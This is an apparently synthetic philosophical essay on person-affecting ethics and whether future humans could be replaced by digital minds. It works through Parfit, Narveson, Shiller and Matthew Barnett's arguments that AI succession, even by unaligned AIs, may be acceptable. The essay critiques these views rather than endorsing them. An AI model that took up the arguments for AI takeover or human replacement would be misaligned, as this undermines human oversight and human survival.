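# Person-affecting ethics and the replacement of future human generations by digital beings

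## The choice between human and digital successors

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will ever live, and how many. Person-affecting views, one family of positions in the field, hold that the moral importance of welfare depends on what happens to particular people, so adding a happy person to the world is not in itself an improvement. Philosophers developed these views in debates about having children, saving lives and slowing climate change. Artificial intelligence adds another case, because future generations might consist of digital beings (artificial minds run on computers) instead of humans.

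This choice is awkward for person-affecting views because neither the humans of the twenty-third century nor the digital beings who might live in their place exist yet. Killing someone alive today affects an existing person. But if one future group comes into existence and the other never does, it is hard to say for whom that is worse. The missing group never exists to lose anything, and the group that does exist seems to have no complaint if its members have good lives.

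The proposal that machines should succeed humanity is older than current AI. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, mentions Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994 as earlier sources. The philosopher Derek Shiller defends the proposal on moral grounds in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that people have a strong moral reason to provide a significantly better world for future generations if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, and that replacing the human species may be one way to do it. He concludes that humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. *Eigenism* (2026) treats much the same reasoning as a warning about utilitarianism, because a utilitarian seems bound to favour replacement if digital minds prove cheaper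 to run and easier to keep happy than humans.

In the first premise, Shiller refers to "future generations" as though they were a single group who could receive a better or worse world. But replacement changes who the beneficiaries are, so a defender of a person-affecting view will want to know whether it makes the world better for anyone.

### Four futures

The table sets out four options. The numbers stand for lifetime welfare, and everyone within a group has the same level.

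| Option | The 8 billion people now alive | Who comes after them | Total welfare (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H**, human continuation | 80 each | 100 billion humans at 80 each | 8,640 |
| **G**, gradual replacement | 80 each | 100 billion digital beings at 120 each | 12,640 |
| **K**, killing replacement | 30 each | the same 100 billion digital beings at 120 each | 12,240 |
| **E**, extinction without successors | 80 each | no one | 640 |

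In G, the people now alive live out their lives, and digital beings succeed them instead of new human generations. In K, somebody kills the people now alive, and the same digital beings succeed them. E is the same as G until the last human dies, after which nobody exists.

Lifetime welfare is the goodness of a whole life for the person who lives it, including the years already behind her. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, uses this notion to say what is bad about dying: the harm of death is the difference between how good a life would have been had it continued and how good it is if it stops now. That is where the 30 in K comes from. Each existing person would have had a life worth 80, the killing cuts it short at 30, and each loses 50. (A real massacre would take more from a child than from someone of ninety. The example ignores this.)

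Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Positive numbers mark good lives and negative numbers mark bad ones. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* uses the same convention. Philosophers disagree about how to define zero. Some compare a life with nonexistence, others with a life constantly at a neutral level, and others with a life that contains nothing good or bad. Every life in the table is well above zero on all of these definitions, so the disagreement makes no difference here.

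A bigger assumption is that the welfare levels in the table can be compared. The difference in welfare between 30 and 80 must be larger than that between 80 and 120, and a digital being's 120 must be on the same scale as a human's 80. The second requirement is hard to meet even between two humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that the standard way of measuring preferences gives the strength of each one only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Anyone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants therefore needs a further rule for comparing a human with a machine. The table assumes that such a rule exists, and its figures are illustrative rather than measured.

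The welfare level of 80 for existing people in H, G and E is also a stipulation, which isolates the question of who comes next. Living people might mind having no human descendants, or might benefit greatly from the technology that makes digital successors possible.

All 8 billion existing people appear in every row, including K. Killing someone does not remove her from what Broome calls the timeless population, meaning everyone who exists at some time in history. It makes her life shorter and usually worse. Someone who is never created has no life to be made shorter or worse. The humans of H are missing from G because they are never created there.

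The comparisons between the rows are therefore of different kinds. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) sorted such choices by whether the same people exist in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number do. G and K form what he calls a Same People Case, because the same 108 billion individuals live in each. H and G form a Mixed Same Number Case, because they contain equally many individuals, of whom 8 billion are shared and 100 billion are different. Any comparison with E is a Different Number Case, the kind Parfit thought hardest.

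The last column shows everyone's combined welfare. On the total view in population ethics, or totalism, a larger total is always better, no matter whose welfare it is, so the ranking from best to worst is G, K, H, E. Compared with H, the killing in K reduces existing people's welfare by 400 billion units, but the digital beings have 4,000 billion more than the humans they replace, so K's total is 3,600 billion higher. A totalist can still object to K because G was available and better, but not if K and H were the only options.

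### The idea that what is bad must be bad for someone

Many people would say that something has gone wrong in a calculation that weighs the lives of 8 billion people against the happiness of beings who need never have existed. This reaction reflects what philosophers call the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit expressed as the claim that what is bad must be bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states more carefully that a choice is wrong, and makes one future worse than another, only if it harms, leaves worse off or otherwise badly affects some person in the worse future, whether already alive or yet to be born. "Person" here has to include any being whose life can go well or badly for it, and so includes digital beings, if they exist.

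Under the person-affecting condition, an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, but being bad for somebody is not enough to make it wrong, since most policies are bad for somebody. The condition also covers people who do not yet exist when the choice is made. If a choice today causes someone born in 2150 to suffer when that same person could have been spared, the condition allows a complaint on her behalf.

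The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson supplied the best-known argument for thinking this way. His *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) defends utilitarians against the charge that they must believe in a duty to have as many happy children as possible. Suppose that average happiness in a country is 1 and that a couple could have a child whose happiness would be 2. The child would raise the average, but Narveson argues that nobody's happiness would have increased. The existing population would be as happy as before. The child would be happy but not happier, because there is no earlier or alternative condition of the child to compare this one with.

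He illustrates the mistake with a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise sharply. The king means that a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. No Fervian who heard the announcement will be better off, because the king has only changed which people the word "Fervians" refers to.

The move from H to G has the same form. Average welfare across all of history, as counted in the table, rises from 80 to about 117. The 8 billion people who exist either way stay at 80, so the entire increase comes from a change in who else exists.

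In 1973 Narveson summed up the idea in a sentence that nearly every later writer on the subject repeats: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it strongly shapes ordinary practice. Economists who estimate the value of safer roads count the years that survivors gain but almost never count the children and grandchildren the survivors go on to have, although the welfare of all those descendants would usually be far greater than the survivors' own gain. In an earlier paper Broome describes a couple who have no children because they expect to be happier without them. Most people think the couple had no reason to create a good life, rather than a reason outweighed by their own interests.

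The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart did not share this intuition. He asked readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million equally happy beings, and said he could not help preferring the second. Narveson replied that anyone is free to prefer it as a matter of taste. That seems too dismissive of a preference Smart presented as humane and sympathetic, but it does show where they disagree. Smart finds value in there being more happiness, while Narveson finds it only in people becoming happier.

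Narveson's own position is also milder than the slogan makes it sound. Decades later, he wrote in *Population and Having Children Now* that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. He still denied that it is good because of what it does to those people, in the way a rescue is good for the person rescued, since before a birth there is no one to give a life to.

Parfit defended a wide principle, a broader relative of person-affecting views, which holds that being caused to exist can benefit a person. He was responding to the non-identity problem, which is that a choice can make future lives go worse without being worse for anyone, because it also changes who exists.

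### Judging outcomes and judging acts

"Neutral" in Narveson's slogan can mean two things. It may mean that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, or that nobody is obliged to create her and nobody is obliged not to. Broome calls the first reading evaluative and the second deontic.

An argument of Broome's, applied to the table, raises a problem for the evaluative reading. The 100 billion digital beings could be added to E with lives at 120, which gives G, or the same beings could be added with lives at 60. If adding them is neutral in the sense that it leaves the world exactly as good as E, then the two larger worlds are exactly as good as each other. But they contain the same individuals, and G is better for all the digital beings and worse for nobody, so neutrality cannot be equality of value. Broome tries looser interpretations and eventually gives up the intuition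 as a claim about goodness, while allowing that it might hold as a claim about what people ought to do.

Parfit likewise states the person-affecting idea as two principles, one about outcomes and one about acts. Under his Narrow Telic Principle, one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. Under his Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. According to Parfit, the philosopher David Boonin accepts only the second, granting that some choices make things go much worse while being worse for nobody, but denying that those choices are wrong. Boonin compares them to declining to give to charity. It would be better if a rich person gave the small sum that would save a distant child, but most people do not think it wrong to keep the money.

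Conversely, someone who adds up welfare and ranks the outcome of K above that of H may still hold that bringing K about is wrong, because killing people violates their rights. Greaves stresses in *Population axiology* that even a moral theory with firm prohibitions needs some account of which states of affairs are better.

For G, the question about acts is harder to specify than the question about the outcome, because the table does not show who does what. Billions of couples might each decide not to have children, or a government might forbid them to. Coercion or deceit would wrong living people whatever came afterwards, but the assumption that existing people live exactly as well in G as in H excludes such wrongs from the example.

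### Why digital beings might have more welfare

All of this assumes that digital beings have welfare that matters morally. If they had none, the 120s in the table would have to be removed, and G would differ from E only in having machinery still running. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar assumption, that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They also endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they are made of.

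Expert opinion gives the assumption some support. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people working in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent put the probability that computers can in principle have subjective experience at 90 per cent, and the probability that such minds will exist by 2100 at 65 per cent. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously. There is less evidence about present systems. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports that the evidence against consciousness in large language models is not decisive, and is much weaker than the evidence against it in simple early chatbots such as ELIZA.

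Consciousness may not be the right test of moral standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who think that an AI system could have welfare or moral standing without being conscious. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted this. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, by contrast, emphasizes the dangers of seeing consciousness in machines that lack it, such as wasted resources and weaker control over unsafe systems.

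If digital beings have welfare, one reason to assign them 120 against a human's 80 is that they could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom identify nine ways this could happen. For example, a digital mind needs no food or housing and does not fall ill. In their illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind running thousands of times faster than a brain could also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

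Other advantages come from design. Evolution shaped human pleasure and pain to promote reproduction, which is why hunger hurts and enjoyment fades with repetition. Engineers could design digital minds without those limits. On theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences, they could also build minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, though some philosophers would deny that satisfying a trivial preference, such as wanting a certain red button pressed, makes anyone better off. Because different advantages matter on different theories of welfare, Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on any one theory being correct.

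Their claim is about what mature technology would make possible, not a forecast that digital lives will go well. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Some expected digital minds to be deliberately designed for well-being, while others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Most also doubted that minds with over a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. The table assumes a far less extreme difference, with digital lives only 1.5 times as good as human ones.

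The figure of 100 billion depends on how digital minds are counted. A company can run many copies of one model at once, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that rival theories of welfare can give conflicting answers about the same future, for instance if digital minds have strong desires but few conscious experiences. The example treats each digital being as a separate individual. Cheap digital lives would probably be far more numerous than human ones, but the example gives G no more successors than H so that the two futures differ only in who the successors are and how well they live.

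## Why the narrow principle condemns killing but not a change of successors

Adding up welfare ranks G above H, and even K above H. A narrow person-affecting principle instead compares how each person's life goes in the two futures. On this principle, one future is worse than the other only if, or to the extent that, it is worse for someone who exists in both.

Parfit distinguishes the "only if" condition from the "in so far as" condition. He calls his "only if" principles, a telic one about outcomes and a deontic one about acts, the Strong Narrow Principles. They can rule out an objection to an outcome or act on the grounds that it is worse for no one, but they can never establish an objection. The "in so far as" condition is the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. That counts against the outcome, but something else may outweigh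 it. The widely accepted Pareto Principle goes further, making an outcome worse overall if it is worse for some people and better for no one.

Someone can hold the weak principle without the strong ones. She might think that other things matter besides harm to people, such as equality or the survival of the human species, and object to digital successors on those other grounds. Someone who accepts the strong principles cannot make those objections.

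### Testing the futures person by person

With four futures there are six pairs to compare. The table shows what each pair means for each group.

| Comparison | 8 billion existing people | 100 billion humans of H | 100 billion digital beings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K with H | Lose 50 each in K | Exist only in H | Exist only in K | K is worse |
| K with G | Lose 50 each in K | Exist in neither | 120 in both | K is worse |
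| K with E | Lose 50 each in K | Exist in neither | Exist only in K | K is worse |
| G with H | 80 in both | Exist only in H | Exist only in G | Neither is worse |
| G with E | 80 in both | Exist in neither | Exist only in G | Neither is worse |
| H with E | 80 in both | Exist only in H | Exist in neither | Neither is worse |

On the narrow principle, K is worse than every alternative. The killing deprives existing people of 400 billion units of welfare. The digital beings in K have 12,000 billion units between them, but these don't count as a gain over H. A life at 120 counts as a gain only if the alternative would have been worse for the being who lives it, and in H that being never exists. So K is worse than H for 8 billion people and better for nobody. The killers can't defend their act with the strong deontic principle either, because their victims are worse off.

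The narrow principle condemns killing but not failing to create someone, even though neither the dead nor the uncreated exist. Parfit argues that killing is bad for the victim because the rest of her life would have been good for her, whereas someone never created has no life to cut short.

The narrow theorist denies that the humans of H have a complaint against G, even if H is what actually happens. A woman born in 2230 might reflect that G would have deprived her of everything she has. The narrow theorist replies that if G had come about, she would never have existed, so G would not have been worse for her. Parfit accepts this reply, although he thinks that existing can be good for her.

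G therefore passes the test, but so does E. Nobody who exists in both E and H does worse in E, so the strong telic principle implies that an empty future cannot be worse than 100 billion good human lives. It also implies that E cannot be worse than G. Anyone who finds it a comfort that digital minds would carry civilisation on after the last human has to get that comfort from somewhere else, because on the narrow principle their existence is no improvement on nothing. (Whether "neither is worse" means that the futures are equally good or that they cannot be ranked is a further dispute.)

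Parfit gives a sharper version of the empty future, in which people discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. The strong principles imply that this outcome is no worse than human survival and that nobody has acted wrongly. If the long lives are better for the people who live them, the weak principle even counts in favour of ending history this way. Parfit thinks the strong principles are deeply mistaken, given what later generations could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he says they are not obviously mistaken, because it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

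### How little the successors' lives matter

Suppose the digital beings in G have lives at 1 instead of 120, barely worth living. The total for G falls from 12,640 billion to 740 billion, far below the 8,640 billion of H. The narrow comparison between G and H does not change, because the existing people are still at 80 in both futures and the successors are still different beings in each. Parfit uses a case of this kind, in which many people have a very high quality of life in one outcome and many other people have lives barely worth living in the other. He thinks the second outcome is clearly worse, and that it is a strong objection to the narrow principles that they cannot imply this.

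Taken strictly, the comparison shows no harm to the digital beings even if they are miserable, since never existing would not have been better for them. Some defenders of the narrow view make an exception and allow that a wretched life can be bad for the person caused to live it. Without the exception, the results are very hard to accept. In another of Parfit's cases, Tom suffers fifty years of pain and Harry suffers one day in the first outcome. In the second, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain, and Harry has two. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, so under the weak principle only his extra day of pain counts, and the first outcome ranks as better despite Tom's fifty years of pain.

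Although the welfare of successors has no effect on the ranking, even the smallest change for existing people decides it. If existing people had 81 each in G instead of 80, H would be worse for 8 billion people and better for no one, so the Pareto Principle would rank G above H. If they had 79 each, it would rank H above G. This difference of one unit per person, or 8 billion units in total, decides the ranking whether the successors in G have lives at 120 or at 1.

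This creates a difficulty for Shiller, who argues that existing people should accept a comparatively small sacrifice for a much better world. On the narrow principle, even a small sacrifice is a reason against replacement, and the better world is no reason for it, because nobody in that world would otherwise have been worse off. The principle therefore permits a change of successors only if it requires no sacrifice from existing people.

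Parfit thinks that giving existing people's interests this much influence distorts the comparison of outcomes. He imagines two outcomes. In the first, Jack lives to 70 and Jane to 80, and Sally never exists. In the second, Jack lives to 71 and Sally to 60, and Jane never exists. Parfit judges the first outcome better because Jack's extra year matters less than the twenty more years that Jane would have than Sally, whereas the weak principle counts only Jack. Parfit allows that people might be obliged to save Jack if he were now 70 and about to die. But he treats this as a claim about what they ought to do, like the duty to save one's own child before a larger number of strangers, and not as a reason to think that the world would go better.

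A run of such choices can lead a long way down. Parfit describes three outcomes with two people in each:

- In D, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50.
- In E, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25.
- In F, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

(His outcome E is not the extinction option also called E.) Kate does better in the second outcome than in the first, and nobody who exists in both does worse, so the weak principle favours the second. It favours the third over the second for the same reason, since Ruth does better in the third. Each step counts as an improvement, but together they reduce 120 years of life to 40.

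A defender of the narrow view can reply that "worse for people" compares only two outcomes at a time, so nothing follows about the first and third outcomes, which have nobody in common. This reply is correct and avoids the most absurd conclusion. But Parfit points out that the defender must still accept both individual steps, and he thinks each is clearly false. His objection is convincing if the narrow principle is used to judge which world is better. It has less force against someone like Boonin, who applies the principle only to acts.

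### Protection that begins with existence

The narrow principle protects anyone who will exist whichever option someone chooses, so the protected group grows over time. Suppose the 100 billion humans of H arrive in ten generations of 10 billion. Once the fourth generation is alive, its members have the same protection that existing people have now. Killing them at 30 when they would have reached 80 deprives them of 500 billion units of welfare, and the principle condemns it. But if they have no children, the six later generations never exist, and the 4,800 billion units of welfare in those lives do not count as a loss to anyone.

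The narrow principle therefore protects every generation once it exists, but never requires that another follow it. If people simply stopped having children, humanity could end with any generation without making things worse for anyone. The principle would allow such an extinction but rule out one that kills people, whenever it happened.

The principle gives digital beings the same protection as soon as they exist. Suppose that G has happened, and that someone with a store of frozen human embryos wants humans to have the planet again. Switching off the digital beings halfway through their lives would reduce each one's welfare from 120 to 60. The new humans' welfare could not offset this loss, whether it was 80 or 200 each, because they would not otherwise have existed. This is K with the roles reversed. The principle would equally condemn switching off one generation of digital beings to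 make room for a happier one.

So the narrow principle contains no preference for humans. It gives no reason against creating digital beings in place of future people, and once those beings exist, it forbids removing them to bring humans back. Anyone who wants a human future cannot defend it with this principle alone.

### Barnett and the comparison with ordinary generations

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, has used similar reasoning in the debate over whether to slow it down. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024) compares three moral perspectives on a future shaped by unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences.

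| Perspective | What matters most | Aligning AI with human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with a focus on the long term | Filling the cosmos with happy beings | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Human species preservationism | The continued existence of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
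| Near-termism, or present-person-affecting views | The lives of people who exist now or will exist soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful, unless the risk of extinction is high |

Barnett finds the total utilitarian and near-termist perspectives compelling and rejects the preservationist perspective, which lies between them. He argues that, for a total utilitarian, an AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because it would probably leave a civilisation behind. The asteroid leads to something like E, while the AIs lead to something like G or K. To separate the preservationist and near-termist perspectives, he imagines delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years to reduce the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. Billions of people would die earlier than they needed to. A preservationist would accept the delay, but a near-termist, who is concerned with people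 now alive, would not.

The near-termist perspective is similar to the narrow principle but not identical. Barnett's group consists of people alive now and perhaps those who will exist within the next hundred years, whereas the narrow principle covers anyone, in any century, who exists in both outcomes being compared. Both views exclude the humans of H and the digital beings of G in a choice between those futures.

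Barnett thinks extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because everybody alive at the time would die. He adds that this would not be far worse than the deaths of billions over several decades, which people already face if ageing remains incurable. In the standing example, however, the 80 that existing people have in H already accounts for deaths from ageing, and the killing in K takes a further 50 from each of them. Ageing becomes a comparable loss only if some available option would have prevented it, which is why Barnett's case depends so much on the medicine that AI might produce.

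In February 2025 Barnett took the comparison with ageing further. Each generation of humans dies, and people who did not previously exist take over the world. Barnett argued that succession by AIs would follow the same basic pattern. He coined the word "shumanity" for the set of all humans now alive. Shumanity and its particular values will disappear whether its successors are human or artificial.

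The comparison fits G very well. In both G and H, the people now alive live to 80 and strangers replace them, so the two cases do not differ under the narrow principle. The comparison does not fit K, where the successors arrive by cutting 8 billion lives short. Barnett says repeatedly that it would be terrible if everyone died, but he also applies the comparison to AIs that drive humans to extinction by force. That goes too far, because one generation does not normally kill the previous one to replace it.

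Barnett also offered a thought experiment with two scenarios. In the first, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens colonise the world. In the second, everyone now alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. But the living fare much better in the first, so this preference would show only that people do not value the species above everything else. Testing whether they value it at all requires holding the fate of the living constant, as the comparison between G and H does.

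Barnett argues that many advocates of delay are really concerned with the human species as a category, and that this is speciesist, meaning that it discriminates between beings by species. He compares it to an ideological nationalism that puts the nation's survival above the welfare of its people. In *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*, he argues that treating AIs fundamentally differently from humans requires a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that they are not human. In his view, it should not matter that they run on silicon, or that deep learning produced them instead of natural selection.

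The narrow principle supports part of this charge. A species is not someone whose life can go worse, so on the strong version its disappearance cannot make an outcome worse. But the principle does not support the more enthusiastic side of Barnett's position. In a February 2024 note on his running page *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (begun in 2020), he described faster AI development as a kind of "population accelerationism" that total utilitarians should welcome, because it could bring very large numbers of AIs into existence. On the narrow principle, those extra lives do not make the outcome better.

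### Replies to Barnett

Some replies concern keeping options open. Emre Kaplan, answering the February 2024 note, argued that AI will probably bring irreversible changes and that people are still learning about it. In his view, raising the chance of reaching "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" by 2 per cent matters far more than reaching utopia ten years earlier. Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that a general rule of delaying large changes would have meant holding back the industrial revolution. Another participant, Michael_PJ, answered that the industrial revolution's good outcome does not show that caution would have been a mistake beforehand.

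A commenter on the April 2024 post argued in total utilitarian terms that if AIs turn out to have moral standing and it would be good for them to spread through the universe, humans can still let them do so later. Barnett answered that this treats waiting for humans to decide as neutral. In his view, people alive today are choosing between two ways of being replaced. They can die of old age and leave the world to new humans, or they can develop AI, risk being replaced by it, and perhaps live much longer.

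One reason to wait is that people in H can move to G later, while nobody in G can easily move back. This matters to anyone unsure which moral view is correct, but much less to someone sure of the narrow principle, since the better future that waiting might secure would mostly benefit people who would not otherwise exist. Barnett's answer depends on waiting making people now alive worse off. If they have 80 either way, as in the standing example, they lose nothing by waiting. He has since relied mainly on the loss to people now alive, and in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) he justifies acceleration largely by the medical progress and prosperity he expects it to bring to billions of them. How much risk they should accept in return is a separate question.

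Other critics disputed the assumption that an AI civilisation would be worth having. One commenter in the February 2025 discussion objected that Barnett's claim that such a civilisation would have moral value comparable to a human one was very strong, and that he had then used the word "speciesism" to shift the burden of proof. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than a human one, and that until there is evidence, people should suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the default.

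A participant in the April 2024 discussion used a toy model to argue that the uncertainty is not symmetrical. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives each human set equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has *S* sets drawn at random from the million. Yours has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being included and a weight of 1/*S* if it is. Its expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, which makes human control a thousand times better by your values.

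The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption of a random draw. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* had already argued against that assumption, on the grounds that AIs trained largely on human data will probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. In the discussion, Barnett added that values also change between human generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force five hundred years ago. His critic agreed that such drift is worrying but expected future humans to stay closer to present values than AIs would, because they share much more background with present humans. The critic's guess seems more reasonable, although neither had evidence about what values advanced AIs would have.

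This dispute presupposes that the value of the successors' lives matters. On the narrow principle it does not, as the fall from 120 to 1 showed. Doubts about AI civilisation therefore weaken Barnett's total utilitarian argument but not his argument from the interests of people now alive. A critic has to reject the strong narrow principle before claiming that a dismal digital future would be worse than a flourishing human one.

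Some participants said that they value human continuity. One was happy to "bite the bullet" and prefer a continuing human civilisation to an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that the living have inherited obligations, through contracts, inheritance and the like, and have no right to trade away the next generation's influence. The strong deontic principle leaves little room for such a duty if the next generation never exists. Parfit discusses a looser principle that would leave more room, on which an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, but can wrong people, including the dead, without making them worse off. Ending the human line might then wrong earlier generations who worked for their descendants, even though it could not wrong the descendants.

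The essay *why i am not a successionist* rejects the idea that people should welcome AI successors. It appeals to a preference for one's own kind, which it describes as biologically hardwired. The author would not sterilise or kill family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Most readers will agree, but killing relatives, or sterilising them against their will, harms people who already exist, so the narrow principle condemns both without appealing to a preference for one's own kind. To test that preference, the example would need relatives who freely decide to have no children, and the reaction to that case is much weaker.

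Barnett asks what exactly such preferences are for. He is partial to his family, his friends and many other people now alive, but he sees no reason to extend that partiality to an abstract species whose future members nobody has met. This position is coherent, but it weakens his charge of speciesism. He also holds that morality "can be anything we want it to be", and says he chooses to give existing humans substantial weight. Someone who gives weight to human continuity as well is making the same kind of choice. When a critic pressed him on this in 2025, he said he had not meant to present his own moral outlook as superior, and that he was objecting to people who defend delay as impartial utilitarianism when their case depends on a preference for humanity. The critic replied that in that case they broadly agreed.

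## Why future humans are as replaceable as anyone not yet born

The narrow principle gives no reason to object to G. Even without digital successors, it gives no reason to object to the worse of two human futures when they contain different individuals, as they usually do.

### How identity depends on conception

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) quotes a woman who found it fascinating to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He points out that we would not have existed, because each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg, and the child would have had only some of her genes.

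Since people might disagree about whether that child would still have been her, Parfit claims only that a person would never have existed if her parents had not conceived her within a month of when they did, because by then the egg would have been different too. He presents this as a fact about human reproduction, not a necessary truth, and thinks every plausible view of personal identity can accept it.

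Three cases from Parfit's 2017 essay illustrate the implications. Ruth is already pregnant, and her child will live to eighty if she takes a painless treatment but die at forty if she doesn't. Refusing would be much worse for that child and clearly wrong. Sarah is not yet pregnant, and any child she conceives will have a disease that does no harm until it kills at forty. Most people think it is not wrong for her to have a child, because forty good years are well worth living. Clare's child will also die at forty if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to eighty. Most people think Clare ought to wait.

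Ruth's refusal and Clare's impatience cannot be wrong for the same reason. Clare's case is the non-identity problem in its simplest form. If she conceives now, her child will have forty good years, and that child would never exist if she waited. Her choice is therefore worse for nobody, so the strong narrow principles imply that it is not wrong and does not make the outcome worse.

Many philosophers have looked for something wrong in how Clare treats her child, such as a special kind of harm or a violated right. Parfit answers by comparing her with Sarah. Both women knowingly conceive a child who will live to forty, so if Sarah treats her child acceptably, so does Clare. The only difference is that Clare could easily have had a different child who would have lived longer. Whatever is wrong with her choice must therefore involve someone who never exists.

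Another difficulty for appeals to rights is that people can waive their rights. Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and found it outrageous to suggest that she should have waited to have a child. If he had a right to a better start in life, he could waive it. Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited and had a different child.

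### Policies that change who is born

Large policies have the same effect on whole populations. Parfit imagines a community that chooses cheap energy, which speeds up global warming and greatly lowers the quality of life several centuries later, when floods, droughts and heat waves kill many people. But the policy also changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and these changes spread until, after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born if the community had chosen differently. (He asks how many people today could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.) The victims of these disasters therefore owe their existence to the policy, and if their lives are worth living, the policy is not worse for them.

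We can add such a policy to the standing example as a fifth future, C. In C, cheap energy raises the people now alive from 80 to 81, and 100 billion humans follow them at 40 each. The example assumes that none of these later humans are the ones who follow in H, though in reality the two groups would overlap for the first few decades. C has a total of 4,648 billion, against 8,640 billion for H. Yet C is better than H for 8 billion people and worse for no one, so the Pareto Principle ranks it above H.

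A narrow view that gives no reason to object to digital successors therefore gives no reason to object to badly off human successors either. On such a view, "future humans" are also not a definite group whom digital beings would displace. Suppose a government delays advanced AI by ten years for the sake of the humans of 2200. The delay will change who meets whom and when they have children, so the humans of 2200 will be different people from those who would have lived without the delay.

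This is awkward for anyone who defends G on the grounds that it is worse for nobody, because the same defence works for C. Parfit thinks the narrow principles have a clearly false implication about cheap energy, and that this is a decisive reason to reject them. Boonin keeps the narrow principle for acts. In one of his cases, a rich society chooses a slightly cheaper source of energy, and five hundred years later toxic waste leaks out and kills tens of thousands of people. He calls the claim that this choice is not wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion", and accepts it because he thinks every other solution is worse.

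Parfit replies with a rival principle, that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other possible act would be worse for no one, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. This gives the expected verdict on Clare, but when applied to H and G, it counts against human continuation. If total welfare measures how well things go, H is much worse than G, and G is worse for nobody. Choosing H would then be wrong unless G has some other moral flaw. So a principle that forbids ruining the climate for future humans may also require replacing them with happier successors.

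The strength of this reason depends on whether it matters that nobody is made better off. Parfit tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first would test pregnant women and treat those with a condition that would otherwise disable the child. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with another condition to wait two months until it disappears. Each would mean 1,000 fewer children a year are born with the same disability. Only the first would make particular children better off, because delaying conception causes different children to be born. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile and calls this the No Difference View.

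On this view, replacing humans at 80 with digital beings at 120 is as great an improvement as raising those humans from 80 to 120. Other philosophers hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which such differences matter but count for less when no particular person gains or loses. In the comparison of K with H, the successors' advantage over the humans they replace is ten times what the living lose. If welfare alone settles the ranking, K is therefore worse only when a difference between two sets of people counts for less than a tenth as much as a loss to particular people. The Two-Tier View reduces the conflict, but with a mild discount K would still rank above H despite the loss to people now alive.

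### "Her child" and "our descendants"

Parfit accepts that, in one sense, Clare's choice is still worse for her child. "Her child" can mean the particular person she gives birth to or whoever turns out to be her child. In the second sense, her child will live to forty if she conceives now and to eighty if she waits.

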